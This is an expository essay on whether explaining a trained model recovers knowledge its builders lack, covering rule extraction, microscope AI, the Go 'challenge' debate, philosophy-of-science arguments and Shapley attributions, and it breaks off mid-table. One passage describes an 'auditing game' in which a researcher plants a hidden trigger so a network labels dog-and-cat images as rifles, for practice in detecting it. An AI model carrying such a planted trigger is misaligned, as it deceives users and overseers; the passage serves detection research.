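# Interpretability as knowledge extraction: whether explaining a trained model recovers knowledge its builders lack

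## The claim that a model knows more than its builders

Interpretability is the study of what a trained machine-learning model has learned and how it produces its outputs. Many researchers use it to find faults in a model before anyone relies on it. Others have the more ambitious aim of learning from the model. They hold that a model that outperforms people has knowledge those people lack, and that explaining the model recovers this knowledge. On this view, called the extraction view, a model can be worth training even if nobody uses its predictions.

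### How a model comes to hold something nobody put there

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a scan or the stones on a Go board, and combines them layer by layer with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The intermediate results are its activations, and the last layer gives the output, perhaps a diagnosis or a move. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, the training data and a loss, which is a single number measuring how wrong the outputs are. The parameters start at random values. A training program then runs examples through the network, works out for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it:

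θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L(θ) for the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and η for the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands or millions of times.

Developers can train a model to do a task without anyone knowing how to solve it. In their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. A small network learned to do these sums using Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. They could have printed every parameter at any time, but they would not have learned from the printout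 what the parameters did.

Most explanations of such networks are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training. Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and a saliency map shows those scores on an image. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen property from the activations, such as whether a chess king is in check. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations and may miss what the network uses. A concept vector is a direction in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, often after comparing examples with and without the concept.

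Probes and concept vectors generally require someone to name a concept first, which makes them hard to use for finding new ones. A sparse autoencoder, which doesn't require this, is a second network that represents the activations using a few active features out of many, ideally each with one meaning. A researcher then tries to work out what the features are. Circuit analysis traces how information flows between components of the network, typically by altering a component and observing how the output changes. Symbolic regression searches for a short equation that reproduces a set of numbers, such as a network's outputs.

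An explanation these tools produce can go wrong in two ways. It may be unfaithful, meaning that it describes the model's computation incorrectly. Or the model itself may be unreliable, meaning that its predictions do not match outcomes in the world, so even a faithful explanation describes a mistake.

### From rule extraction to microscope AI

The extraction view is older than most of these tools. In the early 1990s, many applied AI programs were expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules that engineers had collected by interviewing specialists. Collecting the rules was slow and hard, and *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes the hope that networks trained on cases could make it easier. The survey begins with a network that learned the relations within two invented families, one English and one Italian. Its inputs identified only a person and a relation,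 but one internal unit came to encode nationality, another the generation, and another the branch of the family. A network trained to make the opening call in bridge developed a unit whose input depended on the number of points in the hand. Doctors found rules taken from a medical network "reasonable".

These results impressed people because they matched existing knowledge. Bridge players already count points, and a doctor who finds a rule reasonable is comparing it with existing medicine. Such agreement is good evidence that a method can recover what a network has learned, but no evidence that the network learned anything new.

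Other work of the period came closer to discovery. McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky (1991), in *The Connectionist Scientist Game*, treated extracted rules as hypotheses and tested them by putting them back into the network and resuming training. Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, began with rules from molecular biology, refined them by training a network, and extracted new rules that were nearly as accurate as the network. The extracted rules also did better than those from a system that refined the original rules directly.

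The clearest early test is TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik (1995) designed to turn any trained network into a decision tree, a readable series of questions ending in a classification. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* gives two reasons for wanting such a tree. Users need to understand a system before they can be confident in it, and a system may discover relationships in the data "whose importance was not previously recognized". TREPAN uses the network to label the training examples, then builds the tree one question at a time, generating extra cases for the network to label wherever it needs more. Craven and Shavlik compared the extracted trees with trees that two standard algorithms learned directly from the data.

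| Task | Network accuracy | Best tree learned from data | Tree extracted from network | Extracted tree's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

In every task the tree extracted from the network beat the trees learned directly from the data, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the promoter task. This favours the extraction view, since going through an opaque model produced a better readable one. But some of the gain may come from TREPAN having more cases to work with, rather than from knowledge in the network. The heart-disease data covered only 303 patients, so an ordinary algorithm soon runs out of cases as it divides them into smaller groups, whereas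 TREPAN considered at least 1,000 real or invented cases for every question. The tree was also compared only with trees built by other algorithms, so the results do not show whether it contained anything a cardiologist did not know.

The last column measures agreement with the network, not accuracy. The heart-disease network misclassified about 15% of its test patients, so a tree that always agreed with it would have made all the same errors.

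By the mid-1990s there were enough such methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to review them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) wrote about the knowledge "embedded" in trained networks. *Understanding the data*, an overview of the field, lists accuracy, fidelity to the network, comprehensibility and consistency as the qualities by which researchers compared extracted rules, but does not include novelty.

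The idea returned in the debate over the safety of advanced AI. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) described the thinking of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, systems that take actions in the world. Olah's alternative was to train a model only to predict, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and leave people or some other process to act on those insights. Hubinger called this microscope AI. In the post's example, a microscope applied to Google Translate would give access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system, not only the translations an ordinary user wants. In the comments, Olah confirmed that the account was accurate, said that the idea owed a great deal to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and credited Nick Cammarata with the name.

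Hubinger also quotes an earlier essay in which Olah compared looking at a network's representations to looking through a telescope. One learns something about the telescope, but the remarkable part is what one learns about the stars. Olah concluded that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". This is a claim about the data, and the telescope comparison does not address whether the data give a true picture of the world.

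Olah theorized that very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. In this theory, still more capable models become clearer again. Olah's example was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is more interpretable than the older and weaker AlexNet. Olah expected this improvement to last until about human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. That prediction is a problem for the extraction view, which concerns exactly the models that have passed human level. When a commenter asked about AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, Olah speculated that it must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could grasp them with effort.

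Sharkey and colleagues argue that if an AI outperforms the tools people have designed in a scientific field, this suggests that it represents something about the world that people don't yet know, and that they should be able to learn it by studying the representation. They ask what we could learn about protein folding from protein-structure predictors. A network might find what conventional analysis overlooks, they add, because statistical methods typically assume linear relationships, reflect their users' prior assumptions and cannot handle very large mixed datasets.

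A model's better performance than a hand-made tool only suggests that it contains knowledge its builders lack. The model may have found an unknown regularity, or it may apply familiar regularities to far more cases with far fewer errors, and its score would be the same either way. Someone could also fully understand the network, in the review's sense, without learning anything about proteins, because the review defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals with it.

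Lisa Schut's doctoral thesis, *How machine learning models encode knowledge* (2025), turns this view into a four-stage procedure. The researcher decides what an explanation has to achieve, locates a concept in the model, verifies that the concept influences the model's behaviour, and translates it into a form people can use. The thesis includes a study of teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess experts. Verifying a concept's influence on the model may be enough in chess, because the rules settle who has won and the program's strength is not in doubt. A hospital would need a further stage in which someone checks the concept against patients.

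*Foundational values for foundation models* (2026) argues that in medical imaging, a model's explanations are more likely to reflect the causes of a disease if they are consistent for the same class of patients, especially where several independent models agree or the explanations correlate with conditions known to accompany the disease. Agreement between models helps rule out the quirks of a single training run, but it helps much less against a flaw in the data, since models trained on the same scans can all pick up the same flaw.

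### Extraction and auditing

Most interpretability research has a different purpose from knowledge extraction, but the two are easy to confuse because they use the same tools. In Hubinger's account, Olah ranked auditing first among four benefits of interpretability and microscopes last, and thought microscopes unlikely to compete with agents. An auditor who suspects that a model has learned the wrong thing examines its internals to find out. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher alters a network, perhaps so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another has to work out the change from the network's internals alone. The first researcher knows what changed and can therefore check the second's answer.

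In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should judge their field by the decisions its findings make possible. Most of their examples are repairs: removing unsafe behaviour, correcting mislabelled training data, editing a faulty association. They also count the extraction of chess concepts as a success. Their medical example, though, is a radiologist who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. The radiologist already has a view of which features are relevant and checks the model against it.

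When researchers try to extract new knowledge from a model, nobody already has the answer, unlike in the auditing game, where the first researcher does. Suppose an explanation shows that a model for reading scans relies on a patch of tissue that no textbook considers important. An auditor would see a probable fault, while someone who holds the extraction view would see a possible discovery. The explanation can't settle which it is, so researchers need evidence from outside the model.

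*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses "interpretability" to mean understanding how a model reaches its output, and "explainability" to mean mapping that understanding onto existing knowledge of the physical system. This distinction usefully separates understanding the model from making claims about nature. But to the extent that a model's finding was new, there would be no existing knowledge to map it onto.

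### What it means to know Go

Go looks like a favourable case for the extraction view. Programs are far stronger than any human player, the rules are simple and exact, and there is no concern that the data misrepresent the game. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, used it as a test in a later review of Hubinger's post. By then, players had learned a good deal from Go programs and changed their opinions of many corner sequences, by watching the programs play and consulting their estimates of who was winning. Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from examining a program's internals, and was unsure whether this was for lack of trying. People can often learn from a superior model by studying what it does, so any claim of successful extraction has to be compared with that alternative.

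In *Challenge* (May 2021), Daniel Filan challenged readers to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Anyone who succeeded should be able to predict how the program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy without running it, and to write a new program that plays the same way without copying its parameters. Much of the discussion was about the word "know". Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, complained that Filan had stretched the word until it was no longer well defined, and several other commenters asked Filan to restate the challenge without it. Their examples point to three different things that a program might have.

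One kind of knowledge is ability. Ngo suggested that a trained network knows Go much as a dog knows about running, and doubted that anyone could convert an athlete's instincts into a set of statements. Filan thought that, with a heroic effort, statements of the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y" might cover them. A commenter called ACrackedPot observed that people can move their arms without knowing how arms work; if they did know, they would find it easy to build one. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a post from a Utrecht University project, had likewise argued that whatever AlphaGo had derived about the game was "entirely implicit", and that the only way to get at it was to play against the program. Ability of this sort is real, but people don't gain it by reading an explanation.

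Another sense of "know" is to store information. A chess endgame table lists the correct result for every position with a few pieces left. In a way it holds everything there is to know about those positions, and Paul Christiano, also a safety researcher, noted that one can easily read facts off it, such as that a given position is a win for White. Yet there may be nothing in it to understand beyond the procedure that generated it. The commenter interstice thought that much of a Go network could be similar, for instance a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board whose weights follow no simpler pattern. Research on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to get a model to report information it holds but does not state, uses "know" in this sense.

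Stored information is a weak basis for saying that a model knows more than its builders. The builders have the training data, and whatever a network has learned about the world came from those data or from choices the builders made. In Go, the rules alone determine the true value of every position, and everyone has the rules. The network puts the information in a form that is quick to use. Ngo's definition allows for this, since it requires a mental model that corresponds fairly well to reality and from which the fact "can be fairly easily extracted". The difficulty is deciding who must be able to extract it easily, because the network's next layer may easily use a fact that a person would find very hard to extract.

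The remaining sense of knowledge is justified belief, which means holding a statement to be true for good reasons. Scientific knowledge is of this kind, and Filan said in the longer comment thread that the challenge was about propositional knowledge, "well, actually belief". A network's output seldom comes with reasons that others could check. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, therefore class a model's confident prediction as a judgement and consider it an error to treat it as an observed fact. They call knowledge implicit when it exists only in a model's parameters or activations, and explicit when others can read it, test it against new data and trace where it came from. They think converting implicit knowledge into explicit knowledge is among the things the field does worst.

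The extraction view can slide from one sense of "know" to the next without anyone noticing. People see that a program has an ability, infer that it stores information, and then expect to gain justified beliefs from it. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, traced the mistake to one argument, in which "know" changes meaning: the network can know things, I can know things, therefore I can know what the network knows.

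### Five assumptions

For an explanation of a model to give people knowledge they lacked, five things have to be true.

1. The model outperforms people. Beating an older algorithm is not enough, and neither is beating people on a test that leaves out information they would normally have.
2. The advantage is knowledge, and not speed, search or volume of data. The commenter ESRogs imagined a Go program that consists of an instruction to train for a million years and then play. It would be unbeatable, and before the training began it would know next to nothing.
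3. The knowledge is about the world and not the dataset. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, a regularity that was perfectly real in the photographs.
4. The method reads the knowledge correctly. A model may have found something true about the world while the explanation describes something else.
5. People can understand the result. Some researchers conjecture that people can understand anything a machine knows, while others expect at least part of it to resemble the sum of 20,000 features. A commenter called Nisan suggested a practical measure for Go: whether the program's knowledge would fit into a one-year course for professional players.

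## Philosophical arguments on whether explaining a model explains the world

Suppose a model predicts better than any person, and a researcher can correctly explain how. Philosophers of science disagree about whether the researcher has learned something about the world or only about the model. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that, without further evidence, the researcher has learned only about the model, even if the predictions and the explanation are both perfect.

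### What the two checks measure

Their argument uses four symbols. The phenomenon is a function f, which turns inputs into outcomes. Training searches a set of possible functions, such as all those a given network can represent, and settles on one, h*, that approximates f. An explanation method E then takes h* and produces an explanation g*, perhaps a saliency map or a list of attribution scores, which approximates h*:

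f ← h* ← g*, where g* = E(h*)

Each arrow runs from an approximation to the thing it approximates.

Researchers test the two links separately. To measure reliability, they compare the predictions of h* with real outcomes, and a good result gives them a reason to believe the next prediction. To measure faithfulness, they compare g* with h*, and a good result lets them say what the model computes. But a scientist usually wants an explanation to support a claim about the structure of f. Oh and Jin use "structure" to mean causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, which covers what brings the outcome about, by what steps, and what would have happened if something had been different. Neither test examines that structure, so a researcher could score 100% on both without having checked any claim about how the phenomenon works.

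Tracing a network's circuits gives a more detailed explanation than scoring its inputs does, but the explanation is still about the network. Researchers sometimes compare an explanation with something outside the model, for instance by checking whether a saliency map highlights the region a radiologist outlined. Oh and Jin argue that a match confirms the explanation only if we assume the model already tracks the disease.

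### Three ways a correct explanation can mislead

The easiest case to catch is a shortcut that fails on new data. For example, networks reading chest X-rays relied partly on the letters that mark left and right, and did much worse at new hospitals. The saliency maps were faithful, but they showed reliance on the letters in the same way as reliance on lung tissue. People could tell which was spurious only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists examine.

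A shortcut is much harder to detect if it holds in every population that anyone can test. Oh and Jin's example is how a patient is positioned for the scan. If sick patients always lay one way and healthy patients another, at every hospital within reach, a model that detects the disease and a model that detects the position would make the same predictions on all the available data. No validation check based on that data could tell the two models apart.

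Testing at another hospital has two possible results. If disease and position come apart there, the model that reads position fails, and the shortcut was of the easily caught kind after all. If they still go together, the researchers have learned nothing new. One unusual patient would settle the matter:

| Patient | Position | Model that reads the disease | Model that reads the position |
|---|---|---|---|
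| Sick | Usual for the sick | Sick | Sick |
| Healthy | Usual for the healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| Sick | Usual for the healthy | Sick | Healthy |

The example assumes that the patient in the last row never appears, however many scans researchers collect. Researchers could instead edit an image to add the disease without changing the position, or look for a ward that scans everyone in the same position. To do either, they must already know something about the phenomenon, namely which edit changes the disease or where the correlation fails to hold.

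The explanation is more useful here than Oh and Jin's emphasis suggests. A faithful explanation of one model would highlight diseased tissue, while that of the other would highlight the outline of the body, so a radiologist would see at once which model to distrust. This is harder when nobody recognises the highlighted feature, such as a faint band that might belong to the disease or might come from the way sick patients lie. Researchers can't determine which from the map, but they can learn from it what to look for in a sick patient lying in the healthy position, which they could not have learned from validation scores alone.

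In Oh and Jin's last case, the model uses no shortcut and agrees with f on every possible input, but it computes the output by a different mechanism. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* describes two programs that can illustrate this. Both compute the factorial of a number, which is the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number. The recursive program turns 7! into 7 × 6!, then 6! into 6 × 5!, and so on, putting off all the multiplication until it reaches 1. The iterative program keeps a running product and updates it at each step. If f were a machine that worked recursively and h* were the iterative program, h* would be perfectly reliable and a faithful explanation of it would describe a running product, but anyone who took this as a description of the machine would be wrong.

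If the model happens to share the phenomenon's mechanism, a scientist who trusts the explanation believes something true. Oh and Jin argue that the scientist was lucky, because a colleague with the other model would have the same perfect scores and believe something false. The scores therefore cannot justify the true belief, and on their view a belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge.

How much this weakens the extraction view depends on what someone hoped to extract. A model that matched a phenomenon on every input, including inputs that an experimenter sets by hand, could predict the outcome of any change to those inputs. Such predictions cover a good part of what Oh and Jin call counterfactual organisation, but they don't show how the phenomenon gets from input to outcome. That gap matters little in Go, where players already know the rules and want to know which moves win, but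 in biology researchers are often looking for the steps in between.

### Many models that fit the same data

Statisticians often find that many different models of the same data have about the same error. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for an equation, and generally many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best. Breiman gives three such equations, in which only one variable appears more than once, so each would lead a reader to a different conclusion about which variables matter.

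Neural networks behave the same way. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on simple data with three variables, changing only the random starting values, and found 32 different solutions with about equal error on test data. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that the effect occurs in many real datasets. Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that analysts could not determine which of the models generated the data. Explaining a single trained network therefore explains only one solution among many, and a researcher who retrained the network might get a different account of the same phenomenon.

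Breiman nevertheless thought that accurate models were the better guide to nature. One example used data on 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 measurements for each and a record of who survived. Predicting survival for everyone would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had an error of 17.4% and ranked variables 7 and 11 as the most important. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, had an error of 12.3% and ranked variables 12 and 17 highest. A forest using either of those two variables alone had an error of 14.3%. Breiman concluded that higher accuracy goes with more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data.

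The example partly supports the extraction view, because the more accurate and more opaque model found two useful variables that the readable one had missed. But the two are highly correlated, and using both predicted no better than using one. Breiman calls them surrogates for each other. The forest therefore narrowed 19 candidates to two, but its results don't establish which of them, if either, contributes to patients' deaths.

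McCormick (2026), in *Position*, states the general problem in terms of the set of all mechanisms that would produce the same observations. A question about the mechanism is "identified", or answerable, when every mechanism in the set gives the same answer. Collecting more observations of the same kind may not shrink the set. Scientists usually record proxies for the underlying causes rather than measuring them directly. One can replace a hidden cause with any reversible transformation of it, adjust the assumed measuring process to compensate, and get the same data. McCormick proves this holds even if the measurements are noisy.

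McCormick's historical example is the theory that bad air, or miasma, causes disease. Foul smells and stagnant water did predict outbreaks, and cleaning them up often improved people's health. A model trained on nineteenth-century records could have been accurate, and a faithful explanation of it might well have highlighted the smell. Germ theory was accepted only when new evidence separated the smell from exposure to microbes. Mendel, by contrast, could work out the inheritance of traits in peas from visible features alone, such as seed shape and colour, because controlled crosses and a narrow set of hypotheses left few mechanisms that could explain the results.

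This standard leaves more room for learning from models than Oh and Jin's does. When every surviving mechanism gives the same answer to a question, people can know the answer without knowing which mechanism is right. For example, people who blamed disease on miasma and people who blamed it on germs could agree that a town should clear its sewage, but they would disagree about whether removing the smell was enough.

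### Sullivan on the link between model and phenomenon

Sullivan argues that what stops people from understanding a phenomenon with an opaque model is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. The usual explanation is the model's opacity.

The main example is a model with almost no opacity. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become racially segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. He placed two types of coin on a checkerboard and used one rule to represent a mild preference for neighbours of the same type. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours were of its own type, it moved to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board was segregated, although the rule didn't require any coin's own type to be in the majority.

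Schelling's checkerboard model offers a how-possibly explanation of segregation, because it identifies a mechanism that could produce it. A how-actually explanation would require evidence that people in a real place have the preferences the model assumes, that they move house because of them, and that no other cause overrides them. Studies of this kind came many years after the model and gave it limited support. If they had shown that institutional racism explained every case, the model would still have produced segregation on the checkerboard, but it would have explained no actual city. Studying the program that moved the coins would not have taught anyone more about cities.

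Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One diagnoses melanoma from photographs of moles. Dermatologists already judge moles by their appearance, and much research links appearance to cancer, so doctors can use the network to understand why a mole deserves a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, predicts future illnesses from medical records, which have a weaker link to illness. The network had trouble predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, which makes the frequency of tests a poor indicator of who is ill. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

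The link between model and world is weakest for a network that guessed from dating-site photographs whether people described themselves as gay or straight. When shown five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person of the same sex, it correctly identified which was which for 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But they noted that the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

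Opacity is about the same in all three cases but understanding differs, so Sullivan concludes that opacity is not the main obstacle. The comparison is persuasive, but it poses a problem for the extraction view. The melanoma network gives the most understanding because dermatologists already had most of that understanding. Deep Patient is more likely to reveal something unknown, but the evidence needed to turn its patterns into explanations is missing. Sullivan still thinks either network could point to new patterns worth investigating. A new visible sign of melanoma would be knowledge that doctors lacked, even if nobody could explain why it goes with the disease.

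Other philosophers think Sullivan still overstates how much the models explain. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects to the analogy with Schelling's board. Schelling had a mechanism but lacked evidence that it operated in real cities, whereas developers fit a machine-learning model to real data without identifying the mechanism. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty" and classes such models as phenomenological, meaning that they capture how quantities depend on one another without giving the causes in between. On this account, they do not usually provide even a how-possibly explanation.

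AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, fits Jensen's description. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) use it to argue that evidence for a link between a model and the world is not enough. Developers trained it on about 170,000 known structures, so plenty of high-quality data connect it to real proteins, but its predictions do not explain why a protein folds as it does. Boge and Mosig think scientists also need to know which features a model has picked up on. Sullivan partly agrees, accepting in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that researchers need saliency maps or something similar to rule out obvious proxies, such as the background snow a classifier might use to tell wolves from dogs. In later work, Sullivan says that the higher-level features a model relies on matter, rather than its inner details. Researchers can therefore use interpretability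 to learn which link they need evidence for, but they have to find the evidence elsewhere.

### Three defences

Oh's earlier paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), defends these methods against critics who say that an explanation simple enough to understand must misdescribe a complex model. Oh accepts that such an explanation will be partly false, but replies that scientists routinely learn from deliberate simplifications, so long as they know roughly where the simplification stops being accurate. Oh calls this bounded factivity. Oh also argues that understanding comes from a cycle in which an explanation suggests a hypothesis, existing knowledge helps to interpret it, an experiment or a statistical test checks it, and the result guides the next explanation.

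Oh's one worked example is a study in which networks learned to recognise type 2 diabetes from sections of human pancreas. Textbooks concentrate on the beta cells, which make insulin. The best network relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve tissue, and the explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then directly measured the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The two were significantly closer together in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

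This is a better result than a saliency map alone because the measurement no longer depends on the network, but it is still an association. Oh says it suggests that chemical signals from fat cells affect the islets. In Sullivan's terms, that is a how-possibly explanation until someone interferes with the signals and observes what happens. Oh also concedes that bounded factivity does not yet include a measure of how much simplification is too much.

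Boge and Mosig argue that explanations of a model can lead to genuine understanding of the world when they are part of a wider research process, and that researchers should hold the resulting hypotheses to the same standard as any other in science. They use scurvy to illustrate how a reliable connection can fail unpredictably when its mechanism is unknown. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured scurvy, and from 1797 the British navy gave its sailors a daily ration. But the remedy kept failing for more than a century because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes, and nobody knew why this mattered until chemists identified vitamin C.

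They describe a good test using a measure of explanatory power from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach:

power = [P(H | e, B) − P(H | not e, B)] / [P(H | e, B) + P(H | not e, B)]

H is a hypothesis, e a new result, and B everything known beforehand. P(H | e, B) is the probability of H if the result appears, and P(H | not e, B) is its probability if the result does not appear. The score runs from −1 to 1. If H has a probability of 95% with the result and 5% without it, the score is 0.9. When two hypotheses both fit the existing data, researchers should look for a result that one explains almost perfectly and whose absence the other explains almost perfectly. Scanning the sick patient in the healthy position provides such a test, because the faint band should appear in the scan if it comes from the disease but not if it comes from the position.

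Boge and Mosig also note that researchers can sometimes learn what a model has learned without looking inside it. When particle physicists removed information about certain physical quantities from a network's data, the network's performance collapsed. When they instead supplied the same quantities as extra inputs, performance hardly improved. The network had evidently learned them already. Like a probe, though, this method requires someone to name the quantity first.

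A different defence comes from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain how the process works. The philosopher Juan Durán applies this to computer models. As Oh summarises it, Durán's evidence of reliability includes how well engineers designed and maintain the algorithm, whether it implements accepted scientific theory and satisfies expert assessment, and how scientific communities came to accept it. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives AlphaFold 2 as an example of a model whose track record justifies belief. It has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are very accurate, so it seems fair to believe its next prediction.

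Oh and Jin agree that a model's record of accurate predictions justifies trusting its next prediction, but they deny that it justifies a claim about mechanism, because the record doesn't measure mechanism. A reliabilist could answer by keeping a different record. Suppose researchers had tested several hundred hypotheses drawn from explanations of similar models, and experiments had confirmed most of them. That track record for the whole procedure, from training through explanation to hypothesis, would give some reason to believe the next hypothesis before testing it. The evidence would come from outside the model, as Oh and Jin require, but researchers would not have to start afresh with each hypothesis.

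### Building causes into the model

One reply to Oh and Jin is to restrict training so that only models with the right causal organisation are possible. For example, engineers might force a diagnostic network to estimate the state of the lungs first and then base its diagnosis only on that estimate. A faithful explanation would then describe something real, because the model could not have been built any other way. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) defends a similar idea, arguing that ordinary networks do not meet the conditions for representing a phenomenon scientifically and that constraints taken from theory can supply what is missing.

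Oh and Jin accept that people can learn about the world from such a model, but they attribute this to the constraint, which is itself a claim about the phenomenon that the engineers have only introduced earlier. They add that a constraint works at one level of detail. It can fix which parts of the network feed into which, and so prevent the network from using position in place of disease, but each part may still compute its output differently from how nature does. Engineers could rule this out only by specifying every step by hand, which would leave nothing to discover.

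The reply is right about where the justification comes from, but an assumption can settle part of an answer and leave the rest to the data. Suppose physicists assume that the pull between two bodies weakens as some power of the distance, and use data to find the power. The assumption does not specify that the power is two, but they could not have learned this from the data without it. McCormick makes the same point about machine learning, arguing that complex models allow researchers to exploit such assumptions in many successful scientific systems. A constrained model may therefore yield new knowledge, provided the constraint is true and people have grounds for it other than the model's success.

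### Whether the argument proves too much

If Oh and Jin's argument disqualified everything that needs outside premises, it would disqualify most of science. An astronomer who sees specks near Jupiter through a telescope needs some reason to think the specks are not in the lens. The astronomer can test the telescope by pointing it at a distant building and then walking over to check. People trust what a telescope shows of places they cannot visit because it has been right about places they have checked, and because optics explains how it works. Chris Olah compared interpretability to a telescope, but explanation methods have no comparable theory behind them, and a network that found the true mechanism in one field may use a shortcut in another.

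Scientific theories need outside support too. Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning from learning machines* that astronomers once predicted the planets' movements very well using epicycles, circles whose centres move along other circles, but understood little about why the planets move as they do. Newton's mechanics also predicted well, but in the paper's account it rested on few assumptions, made many predictions that could have failed, and stayed valid far beyond the cases for which Newton devised it. Physicists accepted it for these reasons, rather than because it fitted the existing observations.

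Some philosophers hold that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, the abstract of a talk, applies this "no miracles" argument to AI. The speaker previously argued that an AI version of the argument is at least as plausible as the traditional one. The speaker now has two doubts about that version and proposes a replacement based on a new concept, quasi-representation.

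Whether a model's predictive success is miraculous depends on how often models with the wrong mechanism predict well. Suppose one candidate in ten has the right mechanism, and 90% of those predict well. If only 5% of the others predict well, two out of three successful candidates have the right mechanism. If 60% of the others do, the figure falls to one in seven. Training adjusts a network until it predicts well, whatever its mechanism, which pushes the proportion towards the lower figure. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) add in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that the people who build such models mostly don't use theory from the field they are modelling. Unlike most physical theories, a network has had to agree only with the data, not with other theories.

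Oh and Jin's argument rules out only what they call the strong reading, on which reliability and faithfulness alone are enough to establish how a phenomenon works. They admit that scientists seldom rely on these alone in practice, since someone with an accurate network and a faithful attribution would consult the literature and run further experiments before publishing a claim about mechanism. The argument does not rule out the weak reading, on which an explanation offers a hypothesis worth testing, although they insist that even a hypothesis needs some support from theory, comparable evidence or a possible test before it deserves attention. Sullivan (2023), in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, takes a similar position, comparing ML models to highly simplified toy models that can be useful without resembling what they model.

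On the weak reading, the extraction view is the claim that hypotheses drawn from explanations of strong models are more often true, or easier to find, than hypotheses from other sources. Philosophy cannot settle whether this is so, but researchers can begin to measure it in cases where they already know the answer, such as the laws of planetary orbits, by checking whether the explanation leads them to it.

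## Theorems and control tests on whether explanations reflect what a model learned

A researcher who gets a hypothesis from explaining a model can credit it to the model only if the explanation depends on what the model learned. Explanations also depend on the researcher's choices, even when the model only multiplies two numbers.

### One model, two correct attributions

Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. At (2, 1) the output is 2, and a researcher wants to know how much each input contributed. A common method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The researcher picks a baseline, or reference value, for each input and starts with every input at its baseline. The researcher then switches the inputs to their real values one at a time and records how much the output changes. The change can depend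 on the order, so an input's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

With two inputs there are only two orders. Here is the calculation from two different baselines:

| Baseline | Order | Output at each stage | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x₁ first | f(0,0) = 0, f(2,0) = 0, f(2,1) = 2 | 0 | 2 |
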